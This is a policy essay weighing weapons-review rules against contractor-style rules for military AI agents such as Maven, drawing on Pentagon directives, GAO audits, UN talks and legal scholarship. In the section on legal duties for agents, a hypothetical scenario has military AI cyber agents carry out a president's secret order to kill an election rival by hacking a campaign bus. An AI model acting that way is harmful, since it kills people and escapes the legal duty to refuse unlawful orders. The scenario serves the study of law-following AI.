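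The definitions can also be read in more than one way. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew to a gas station that its operators had chosen and picked the exact target itself. If an American unit had sent it, one lawyer could call it autonomous because the drone selected the target, while another could call it semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, because the operators had already selected a group of targets, the equipment at that station. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them.

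Maven and Agent Network are probably outside senior review, because the directive covers weapon systems and both leave the choice of target to a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected more broadly, calling the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. If the Pentagon met the deadline, a newer text has already replaced parts of the 2023 version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June, warning that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies and asking what the Pentagon would do to limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced human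 judgement.

Some lawmakers want to move parts of the directive into law, where a president could not change them alone. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes one set of provisions, which is in the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. It also calls for human judgement but does not define what that involves. A separate Senate bill, S. 4697, would define semi-autonomous weapons in statute.

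### Software that changes after approval

Language models change often. Kane and Chaudhry argued in August that this makes the old testing method obsolete, which they call "test now, deploy forever". If each of the eight vendors on the Pentagon's most secret networks released three major models a year, testers would face a new one about every two weeks, not counting smaller updates.

Assaad and Dorsey want continuous or repeated legal reviews for such systems. The 2023 directive partly requires this for autonomous weapons. Engineers have to retest a system after changes, and a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially. Deciding whether a change is substantial is fairly simple for a new warhead. It is harder for a language model, because a company may change the training in ways it does not disclose, and the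 effect on a particular military task may only show up in use.

A system's use can change even if its software doesn't. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey recount how its operators experimented with it until it became a targeting tool, a change the two call "intention creep". A lawyer who had approved Maven for sorting video would have approved a quite different use from the one Central Command made of it against Iran.

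General-purpose models such as Claude and Grok also skip the start of the sequence, because nobody at the Pentagon wrote a requirement for them. Companies built them for the general market and the armed forces then looked for uses, so testers have no military specification to measure them against. Under long-standing federal purchasing rules, officials are supposed to rely on the seller's own quality checks when they buy commercial products. This is sensible for ordinary goods such as office chairs, but less so for AI models put to military use. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, were for prototypes. Congress exempted this type of deal from most purchasing rules so that the armed forces could try new technology quickly.

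Buyers could make up for some of this by writing contracts that require test results, access to data or notice of updates. To do that well, they need to know which terms have worked before. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Defense Department was not prepared to collect such lessons from its AI purchases because its policies did not require it.

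### Does decision-support software need a weapons review?

Article 36 does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Lawyers agree that a missile needs a review, but they disagree about whether targeting software like Maven, which carries no explosives, needs one.

On the narrow reading, a means of warfare is a weapon, a weapon system or a platform that armed forces use to attack. Armies do not review maps, radios or binoculars, although soldiers use all three to find targets. In 2011 the US Air Force drew a similar line for cyber operations, requiring legal reviews of software that disrupts or destroys enemy computer systems but not of software that only gains access to collect data. The usual review questions also fit targeting software badly, since a list of coordinates cannot cause needless suffering and a person decides whether to act on it. Supporters of this reading can add that the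 duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to every strike.

On the broad reading, the drafters mentioned means and methods to cover more than munitions. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide, a weapons review covers how forces use a weapon, as set out in their doctrine and procedures. If a headquarters reorganises its work so that software proposes hundreds of targets a day and officers have seconds to check each one, that is arguably a new method of warfare, even if the missiles are 30 years old. Article 36 also requires review against every rule of international law that binds the state, including the duty to take precautions, which rushed checking could breach. Assaad and Dorsey treat decision-support systems as reviewable and want states to demand proof of compliance from companies before buying.

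The broad reading seems more convincing for Maven than for simpler software. Maven takes its user from target to attack order in one program, so it resembles a fire-control system more than a map, while a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports is more like a map. CSIS goes further than most and would treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon's dictionary could be read to allow this, because it defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel.

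In practice, the two readings differ most before the software goes into use. Only the broad reading requires a lawyer to ask at that stage how often the software mistakes a school for a barracks, or how long an officer needs to catch the mistake. Even then, the example of Lavender suggests that a lenient reviewer might approve the software.

### The January 2026 strategy and the testing offices

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left the statutes on testing in place but set up a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry say the board can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. The operational testing of major programmes has a basis in law, but many checks on AI are non-statutory, including the legal review of weapons and Directive 3000.09, which are both Pentagon policy. Kane and Chaudhry do not list legal review among the board's subjects, and American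 forces would still be bound by the law of war under any waiver.

The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI", its name since 2021 for efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. The term now includes using models that are free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes the strategy's instruction to work on "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" and its plan to use agents for tasks up to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth justified this approach in a speech that month by saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

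That argument deserves some weight, because slow purchasing hurts soldiers who need a defence against drones now. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They object that the Pentagon did not build enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. NSPM-11 lists assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable and controllable and follow the law, as one of its four pillars, but they note that it names no office to provide it and directs no money to it. Removing barriers has not always produced speed either, since the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

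The Pentagon's capacity for independent testing has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff from 94 people to about 45 and to end its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still have their own testers, but these answer to the services that want the weapons. Later that year, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (Military.com, 2025) reported that GAO had found the Pentagon needed new or revised policies to modernise its testing.

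The Pentagon is still writing rules as well as removing them. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) covers guidance that took effect on 8 September. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo on speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as a reform of historically lengthy processes.

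### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, provides the best available evidence on how the Pentagon applies its own AI guidelines. It examines the six Responsible AI tenets that the deputy defence secretary set out in a 2021 memo, which cover areas such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The tenets are weaker than weapons rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are "not a department instruction", although the Pentagon has signalled that its staff should follow them.

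GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the four largest services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main counts:

| Question about the selected project | Answers from the ten components |
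|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Did any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has the component set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in its guidance? | Nine yes |

The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, because someone has to keep watching a system that changes after approval. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. Ten projects are a small share of the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and GAO warns against generalising from them. Officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, so it describes practice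 before the January strategy.

GAO's findings about the central offices do not depend on the sample. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. The division in charge of the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished.

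Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two further complaints, one from the Marine Corps that the tools for applying the guidelines were not available on classified systems, and one from the Air Force that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. The Air Force's problem is hard to fix with testing staff alone, because the military can examine only what the seller lets it see. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to act on staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

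### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group worked on a draft that could become the basis of new rules. The 2025 versions would ban autonomous weapons that forces cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law. For all other autonomous weapons, they call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on targets, area and duration. They also call for legal reviews and training for users.

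If the draft became a treaty, every state that joined would have to review the legality of autonomous weapons, including any state that had not joined Additional Protocol I. But the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is close to the Pentagon's, does not cover Maven or Agent Network as long as a person orders each strike.

The parties took up the text at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Travers's *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026) had described the text before the conference as a possible basis for a future instrument. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block any majority. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports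 that the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The parties agreed to keep talking and left open whether any future measures would be binding.

Support for voluntary commitments has also fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, by Hiebert's count, and the United States did not.

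Supporters of a treaty could pursue it in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. A treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined it, and the governments that blocked a mandate in Geneva probably wouldn't join.

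## The case for weapons rules

Governments meeting in Geneva had provisionally agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon before they failed to agree on a treaty. The UN expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes such a weapon as weapons combined with other technology. By that description, an autonomous weapon is something people use, like a missile, so weapons rules apply to it.

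The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several scholars also classify autonomous systems as weapons, although they disagree about what should follow. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons aimed at people. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) rejects a general ban. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that commanders will sometimes be legally required to use such a weapon because the alternative would kill more civilians. None of these papers is about contractor rules, but most of their reasons for treating an autonomous system as a weapon also count against treating it as a hired guard.

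### Only people can breach a duty

The most basic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The law of war gives duties to those who can obey or break them.
2. Only states, armed groups and people can do that.
3. So a machine has no duties, and rules written for those who have duties cannot govern it.

States accepted the second premise in the GGE on LAWS draft, which places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Wood defends it on philosophical grounds, arguing that Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence", that an act needs an actor, and that a machine only executes a process a combatant has started. An artillery shell that drifts off course does not decide to hit a farmhouse, and Wood thinks the same is true of a drone that uses machine learning, even if its behaviour is partly random. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons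 and International Humanitarian Law*, adds that only human beings can deliberately choose to break the rules they were told to follow. He concedes in a footnote that words like "atrocity" and "violation" do not really fit a machine.

This view demands a lot of commanders. According to the ICRC, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, since nobody will make a legal judgement after that. The person must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, over the whole area and the whole time it is active. An officer who posts a hired guard at a gate doesn't have to foresee every shot, because the guard has legal duties too.

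The argument holds for the AI system but not for the supplier, whose staff do have duties. It also doesn't prove that everything without duties is a weapon, since a map, like Maven, has no duties. The ICRC paper excludes decision-support systems, so anyone who wants weapons rules for Maven or Agent Network also needs the broad reading of Article 36.

### "Robot soldier" or "weapon"

Tim McFarland, who has written a book on autonomous weapons and the law, asked in *Is an autonomous weapon system just a machine* (Cambridge Blog, 2020) whether lawyers should judge these systems by the rules for weapons or by the obligations of the soldiers they replace. He doubted that regulation could make progress until governments settled this. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had already explained in *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2008) why the choice matters.

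Carpenter wrote that a weapon must by its nature be able to discriminate between civilians and combatants, and that its users must be able to control its effects. Its designers have to show that it meets both requirements. Soldiers only have to try to discriminate, and people accept that they sometimes fail. Militaries also deploy soldiers even though commanders cannot fully control them afterwards, while the same lack of control counted heavily against older landmines. If the law treated robots as soldiers, their designers would probably only need to show that the robots were likely to do better than people.

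Suppose a patrol robot mistakes 3 in every 100 civilians it meets for fighters, while soldiers on the same patrol mistake 5. The robot would pass if it were judged as a soldier, because it makes fewer mistakes than the human soldiers. Weapons rules would also require the army to show that it can direct the robot at military targets in the places where it plans to use it, and a 3 per cent error rate might well be too high in a crowded market.

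However, the weapons test is easier to pass than Carpenter's account suggests. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if forces could never use it without excessive risk to civilians. Their example is the Scud missile, which was far too inaccurate for the cities Iraq fired it at in the 1991 Gulf War but would have been lawful against troops in open desert. By this standard, a reviewer could approve the patrol robot for an empty border strip and leave the commander to decide whether to use it in the market. They also insist that the law may not hold autonomous systems to a higher standard than human-operated ones, which again means comparing machines with people.

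The ICRC applies a stricter standard. It regards using a weapon as "tantamount to blind firing" if users cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do. It concludes that some systems based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so illegal everywhere. How much classifying an AI system as a weapon protects civilians therefore depends heavily on which standard the reviewer applies.

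A security contractor may have to show that it has vetted and trained its guards, but nobody asks it to prove how often they confuse a civilian with a fighter.

### Keeping the blame on people

People who have made a fatal mistake have a motive to blame something else. If an army lists an AI agent as personnel, they can easily blame the agent, and the blame stops there even though nobody can jail software or make it pay damages. On this argument, the law should class the system as a tool, so that a person is always held responsible for any fault.

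PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, holds that a person who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon is the criminal and the weapon is the tool. Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) opens with an old line, usually credited to Seneca, that a sword is never a killer. The UN draft contains the sentence "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). Schmitt and Stop Killer Robots are on opposite sides of the debate over a ban.

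Outside war, at least one company has already tried to blame its AI for a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. This suggests that courts can reject the excuse when they hear it, but after an air strike there is often no outside tribunal to hear it.

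Calling the system a tool lets people blame a malfunction instead. Schmitt and Thurnher compare an autonomous system that exceeds its limits to a missile that loses guidance, and nobody is usually criminally liable for a genuine malfunction. They also call it "spurious" to suggest that designers could be liable for war crimes, unless they built the system to commit one. A company that sold a carelessly designed system would thus face little risk of liability under the law of war, although it could still face penalties under its contract.

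Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI agent, including autonomous weapons, as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation. Whoever is responsible for the agent would then be known before anything went wrong. For a military agent, this seems more useful than calling it personnel.

### Stopping a system before it harms anyone

The argument from prevention runs as follows:

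1. Nobody can undo a death, and the threat of punishment does not deter software.
2. A weapons review comes before first use, whereas contractor rules mostly respond to what a contractor has already done.
3. So weapons rules are the better protection against harm from AI.

The first premise is also stronger for software because every copy of a model has the same faults. A company can send home one guard who has poor judgement, but hundreds of drones may be running a model with poor judgement on the same day.

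Sassòli gives another reason to act early. He thinks it is more reasonable to expect compliance from someone who builds a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on a battlefield. A machine feels no fear or hatred, and it can hold its fire longer because it has no life to protect. He hopes that autonomous weapons will eventually improve respect for the law, but he sets three conditions. The weapons must be able to perceive the legally relevant information, they must be able to apply the law to it, and their makers must be able to ensure that they do nothing the makers did not want. Builders of today's language models cannot guarantee the third condition.

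The ICRC also argues that the most successful weapons bans came before armies had fielded the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. Armies were already using landmines when states restricted them in 1980. States tightened the restrictions in 1996 and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines only in 1997. Casualties have fallen greatly since then, but some military powers still refuse to give the mines up before their rivals do. These were treaty bans, so they are only indirect evidence for weapons reviews, which each government carries out on its own and may keep secret.

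The second premise is only partly true. Contractor rules include vetting and training before anyone deploys, and a weapons review leaves many questions until later. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that reviewers generally do not consider proportionality or precautions, because both depend on the circumstances of a particular attack. A reviewer could therefore have approved Maven without asking how old its records of buildings in Minab were. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that reviews will restrict autonomous weapons as a class. The ICRC, by contrast, believes that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it wants in a treaty, but that reviews are not enough on their own.

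### Offices that already exist

Extending weapons rules to AI should be quicker than building a new system of supervision, because some states already have lawyers who review weapons, engineers who test them, and test ranges. International supervision of contractors is more limited, since the industry association ICoCA takes complaints only against its own member companies.

Schmitt and Thurnher offer some support for governing military AI like weapons. They expected autonomous weapons to be hard to review, and said lawyers would have to work closely with computer scientists and engineers to understand how reliable a system was. But they thought the difficulty was much the same as for other complicated modern weapons, which American reviewers handled "without fanfare or criticism". The US Air Force had by then extended its reviews to cyber capabilities, so reviewing software was not new.

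The staff who already test and review weapons are a good reason not to start from nothing, but a weak reason to prefer weapons rules to contractor rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff by about half, and at most about twenty states have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons. Contractor rules would also have existing staff to draw on, since the Pentagon employs thousands of contracting officers who could supervise AI suppliers.

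### An agent with no fixed use

General-purpose agents are the biggest problem for this case. A reviewer judges a weapon by its intended use. An anti-tank missile has one intended use, but an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language may schedule fuel deliveries and rank targets on the same day. Nobody can list everything officers will ask of it, so a reviewer has no definite set of normal uses to check against the law.

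Defenders of weapons rules can reply that reviewers should approve particular uses rather than the agent as a whole. An approval might cover one version of a model, used in Maven at Central Command to rank military vehicles in drone video of a named area. It would not cover ranking buildings or people, or use at any other headquarters, and it would lapse when the supplier changed the model.

Much of this is already in the UN draft. Besides the limits on targets, area and duration, it would have states cap the number of engagements and prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. It would also have them review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects and engages targets. The ICRC considers a new review legally required in such cases, including when machine learning has changed the system. For a language model, new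 training, new instructions from the supplier, and access to new data or tools would all have to count as material changes.

Wood argues that the legal question is whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission, not whether it is predictable in general. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may be lawful on an empty plain and unlawful beside a building site. The less predictable the system, the fewer missions a commander may use it for. This reasoning assumes that tests on a stated task show how an agent will behave in the field, which is disputed.

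Limits that exist only on paper are easy to ignore. Regulators approve medicines for stated illnesses, but doctors often prescribe them for others. Maven's growth from video analysis into targeting shows how readily military users also extend a tool beyond its original purpose. The limits would hold better if engineers built them into the software. For example, an agent approved for sorting video would have no access to the tools that match targets with weapons.

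The reply would require a large staff. If each of the eight vendors released three major models a year, approving all 24 for ten military tasks each would take 240 reviews. If a team of a lawyer, two engineers and a tester needed three weeks per review, the reviews would take 720 weeks of team time, so the Pentagon would need about 16 teams, or 64 people, working all year. The real numbers could be quite different, but Hegseth's order left the operational test office with about 45 people, who have other weapons to test.

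The Pentagon could reduce the cost of review by automating the tests, by reviewing only tasks related to the use of force, or by skipping some releases. Skipping releases would conflict with its policy of adopting the most advanced models within 30 days, and even a three-week review would use up most of that time. Review would also delay updates that fix dangerous faults, unless reviewers had a faster procedure for them.

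This scheme also has a less obvious drawback. Armed forces want general-purpose agents partly for work that nobody listed in advance, and a reviewer would have to refuse to approve that work. An agent that may only rank vehicles in video of one area is not very different from the narrow AI that the Pentagon used for years.

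## The case for contractor rules

In the US Navy, engineers inspect an aircraft and certify that a qualified pilot can fly it safely. A commanding officer decides whether the pilot is qualified, based largely on trust in how the pilot will act when something goes wrong. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, observes that autonomous aircraft do not fit this arrangement because they have no responsible pilot to trust.

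Suppose an officer tells an AI agent to find the air-defence units that threaten tomorrow's flights. The agent has to decide what counts as a threat, which databases to rely on and when to stop looking. Testers who inspect the software beforehand can't check those choices, because the choices depend on instructions nobody has written yet. Armed forces handle the same uncertainty about people by limiting what they may do, supervising them and removing those who do badly. The case for contractor rules is that an agent that interprets instructions needs these controls in addition to weapons reviews.

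Few authors defend contractor rules for AI as a complete package, so the case has to be assembled from narrower proposals. Several of these compare the agent with a soldier or an employee instead of a contractor, but the controls they borrow are much the same.

### Technology firms under the industry code

The most direct proposal, made by the legal scholar Asaf Lubin in *AI Broke the Code*, is to extend the International Code of Conduct, the security industry's voluntary code, to firms that supply military technology. Lubin's main example is Anduril, an American company that makes surveillance towers, drones and Lattice, software that combines sensor data to detect and respond to threats. The Code's definition of security services includes operational support for armed forces, such as intelligence and surveillance work, so it may already cover part of Anduril's business. It is unclear whether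 it covers cloud providers, satellite operators and sellers of software with both civilian and military uses.

Lubin would define a security service by its effects instead of its form. Under that test, a cloud company would probably be providing a security service if it hosted a targeting system, but not if it hosted an army's payroll. The test works well for classifying AI firms because they rarely describe themselves as part of the security industry.

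The proposal also adds duties at the design stage. Article 25 of the Code asks companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that clients do not use their goods and services to violate human rights or the law of war. Lubin thinks this comes too late for software, because engineers have by then made thousands of choices that embody legal judgements. For example, they decide how confident a model must be before it marks a building as a target, and whether the screen shows when an analyst last checked the building's record. Showing this date might have helped at Minab. Article 25 also rules out goods "derived from" violations. Lubin suggests that this wording could already justify making a company delete a model trained on unlawfully gathered data.

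Finally, Lubin wants clearer rules on privacy and data protection in wartime, about which the law of war has little to say.

The Code is a weak tool for this, as Lubin admits. Its association cannot compel a company to hand over evidence, its rulings are not binding, and the number of participating states and companies has fallen significantly. Anduril or Palantir would have little reason to join unless the Pentagon made membership a condition of its contracts.

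Lubin also asks whether governments should outsource some of this work at all. The March 2025 UN draft on private military and security companies would forbid states to contract out combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier versions also listed intelligence collection. If governments restored that item, companies might be barred from some of the work they now do with AI, however well governments supervised them.

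### Agents as subordinates

Lubin's proposals govern the company and leave the agent itself to the company's engineers. Clark and Patt, in *Treat AI As Intelligence — Not Technology*, focus more on how officers should work with the agent. Writing soon after an AI agent beat an experienced fighter pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020, they argue that an officer can lead a squad without knowing any biology, but has to know what each soldier is good at and what motivates them. They say officers should likewise learn what data an AI system uses, what goal it pursues and how.

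One essay compares choosing an AI system with recruiting. The military tests recruits for aptitude before it assigns them to electronics or aviation, and it could match different kinds of AI to different jobs in the same way. The essay also endorses buying AI as a continuing service, with data management, testing and updates in the contract, which is close to a contract for work. But it is about management and does not discuss legal responsibility, so it supports contractor rules only in part.

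*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), by an Air Force cyber officer, goes further and calls agents "agentic warfighters". An agent here is a model plus its tools, memory and planning software. Several agents with a mission and a human commander form an agentic unit. Nichols wants commanders to qualify agents for particular tasks, as they do with people, and to keep a record of every order.

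The best evidence for qualifying agents by task comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who judged the model by its average or its most impressive result would trust it with the wrong jobs.

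Nichols proposes a trial in which about six officers each run an agentic unit for a year. Each unit would have ten people: the commander, a deputy, a mission commander, an officer who certifies the agents, a lawyer, and five non-commissioned officers who turn the commander's intent into standards and carry out the missions. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations. The certifying officer would have to reapprove any model that was retrained.

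The evidence that such units would work is thin. Nichols runs dozens of agents on home computers to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. When they fail, Nichols loses money, and the essay acknowledges that a basement hobby does not translate to combat. It also says that the military should not yet let agentic units use physical force.

Nichols's account fits contractors less well than soldiers. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the agent answers to both the military unit and the vendor, and Nichols considers this a defect because only one of them can be the commander. But contractor rules are designed for that situation. A security guard has an employer and a client, and the contract specifies what each may order the guard to do. Nichols would avoid the problem by having units run models they control, which would also leave less for contractor rules to govern.

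### Legal duties for agents

Supporters of weapons rules are right that a machine has no legal duties under present law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, agrees that telling an AI to follow the law is now a bit like telling a cow to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the law to make an AI agent a "legal actor". The law would then treat the agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it, but this status alone would not give it any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal critically and looks to Spanish law for a parallel.

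The main contrast is between a law-following agent and an "AI henchman", both loyal to the person they work for. The henchman obeys the law only when breaking it would do that person more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In one scenario set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI cyber agents to assassinate an election rival. The agents find the rival's travel plans, hack a self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, while imitating the code of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey that order, and at least some of them would refuse it.

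O'Keefe and colleagues focus on government because lawsuits and prosecutions are weakest there. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state, so the threat of a later penalty may not deter them. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require anyone who wanted to use an AI agent in a high-stakes setting to show first that it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this requirement to any agent that receives government power.

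Proponents of law-following AI don't expect agents to obey every law perfectly, and they leave open which laws should count and how much legal risk an agent may run. The idea is still at the research stage. More than forty scholars discussed it over three days in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to state a consensus.

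In targeting, getting the facts right is probably a bigger obstacle than knowing the law. GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules correctly in 82 per cent of cases on one benchmark, and today's models are much better. But the duty of distinction depends on facts, and an agent that knew the law perfectly could still have put the Minab school on a target list if its database described the building as part of a military base.

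It is also unclear what a legal duty adds when nobody can punish the agent for breaking it. In practice, the requirement would fall on the people who build and deploy the agent, who would have to demonstrate its behaviour before using it. That looks much like a weapons review, except that reviewers, who now ask whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, would face the harder question of whether the agent stays within the law when its user does not.

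### Licensing by examination

A driving examiner judges learners by watching them drive, not by inspecting their brains, and a licence for a car does not cover a lorry. Several engineers have proposed licensing autonomous systems in a similar way. Tate, Grier and colleagues studied the idea for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises it. Their paper, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, starts from the problem that a system that keeps learning may respond differently to the same input next month, which makes comprehensive testing impractical or impossible.

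Under their scheme, testers gather evidence throughout development and use. A certifying authority then licenses the system for the conditions in which the evidence shows it is dependable. A later brief from IDA adds that the authority might license only certain combinations of people and machines. For example, a planning agent might be safe with an experienced targeting officer, who notices a strange suggestion, but unsafe with a new officer.

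This licence resembles approving an agent for particular uses, which supporters of weapons rules also recommend. The main difference is that a weapons approval applies to the equipment, while this licence can apply to a team and depends on how the team keeps performing.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), the roboticist Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, proposes that any autonomous weapon that attacks moving or unexpected targets should have to prove that it is significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at following the rules of engagement. Human performance is a lower standard than one might hope. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

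Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. But a weapon that passes the examination can still hit the wrong target if people make mistakes earlier. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because intelligence officers, relying partly on faulty maps, had supplied the wrong coordinates. For this reason, Cummings would also have senior officials certify the choice of target.

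That proposal came before today's language models, and Cummings does not yet support extending it to them. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a ban on using generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon until researchers can predict when it will produce false output. On this view, licensing is the right system for some autonomous weapons, but agents based on language models aren't ready to be licensed.

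### From contractor practice to AI practice

None of these proposals offers a full set of contractor rules for AI. The Montreux Document provides a more complete list to work from, and most of its good practices for states that hire companies have a plausible counterpart for AI.

| Practice for contractors | Counterpart for an AI agent | Does anyone do it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded functions: the state decides which services not to outsource | A list of tasks that no agent may perform, such as ordering an attack | Partly. The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets, but officials may approve weapons that do |
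| Past-conduct checks on the company and its staff | A record of incidents and test results for each version of a model, and for its supplier | Partly. Some results and incidents are public, but auditors found the Pentagon unprepared to collect lessons from its AI purchases |
| Training for the specific task and place | A test for each task, repeated after every significant update | Partly. The 2023 directive requires this of autonomous weapons, and Nichols proposes it for other agents |
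| Written limits on force | Limits on targets, area and time, preferably built into the software | Yes, for autonomous weapons under the 2023 directive |
| Visible identification | A unique identity for each agent, a version number and a named person responsible | Proposed, for example by Blycha and colleagues |
| Incident reporting | A report of every harmful or unauthorised action | Partly. Some companies disclose incidents voluntarily, and a US defence bill would make the Pentagon report those with autonomous weapons |
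| The same standards for subcontractors | The same terms for model makers and cloud hosts, and for agents that other agents start | Partly. Defence contracts pass some terms down to subcontractors, but counting sub-agents is only a proposal |
| On-site supervisors | A person who watches the agent's work and can stop it, with a log for later review | Partly. Seven of the ten projects that auditors surveyed planned continuous monitoring |
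| Power to remove individuals or end the contract | Power to stop one agent, restore an earlier version or drop the supplier | Yes. The US government ordered federal agencies in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models |

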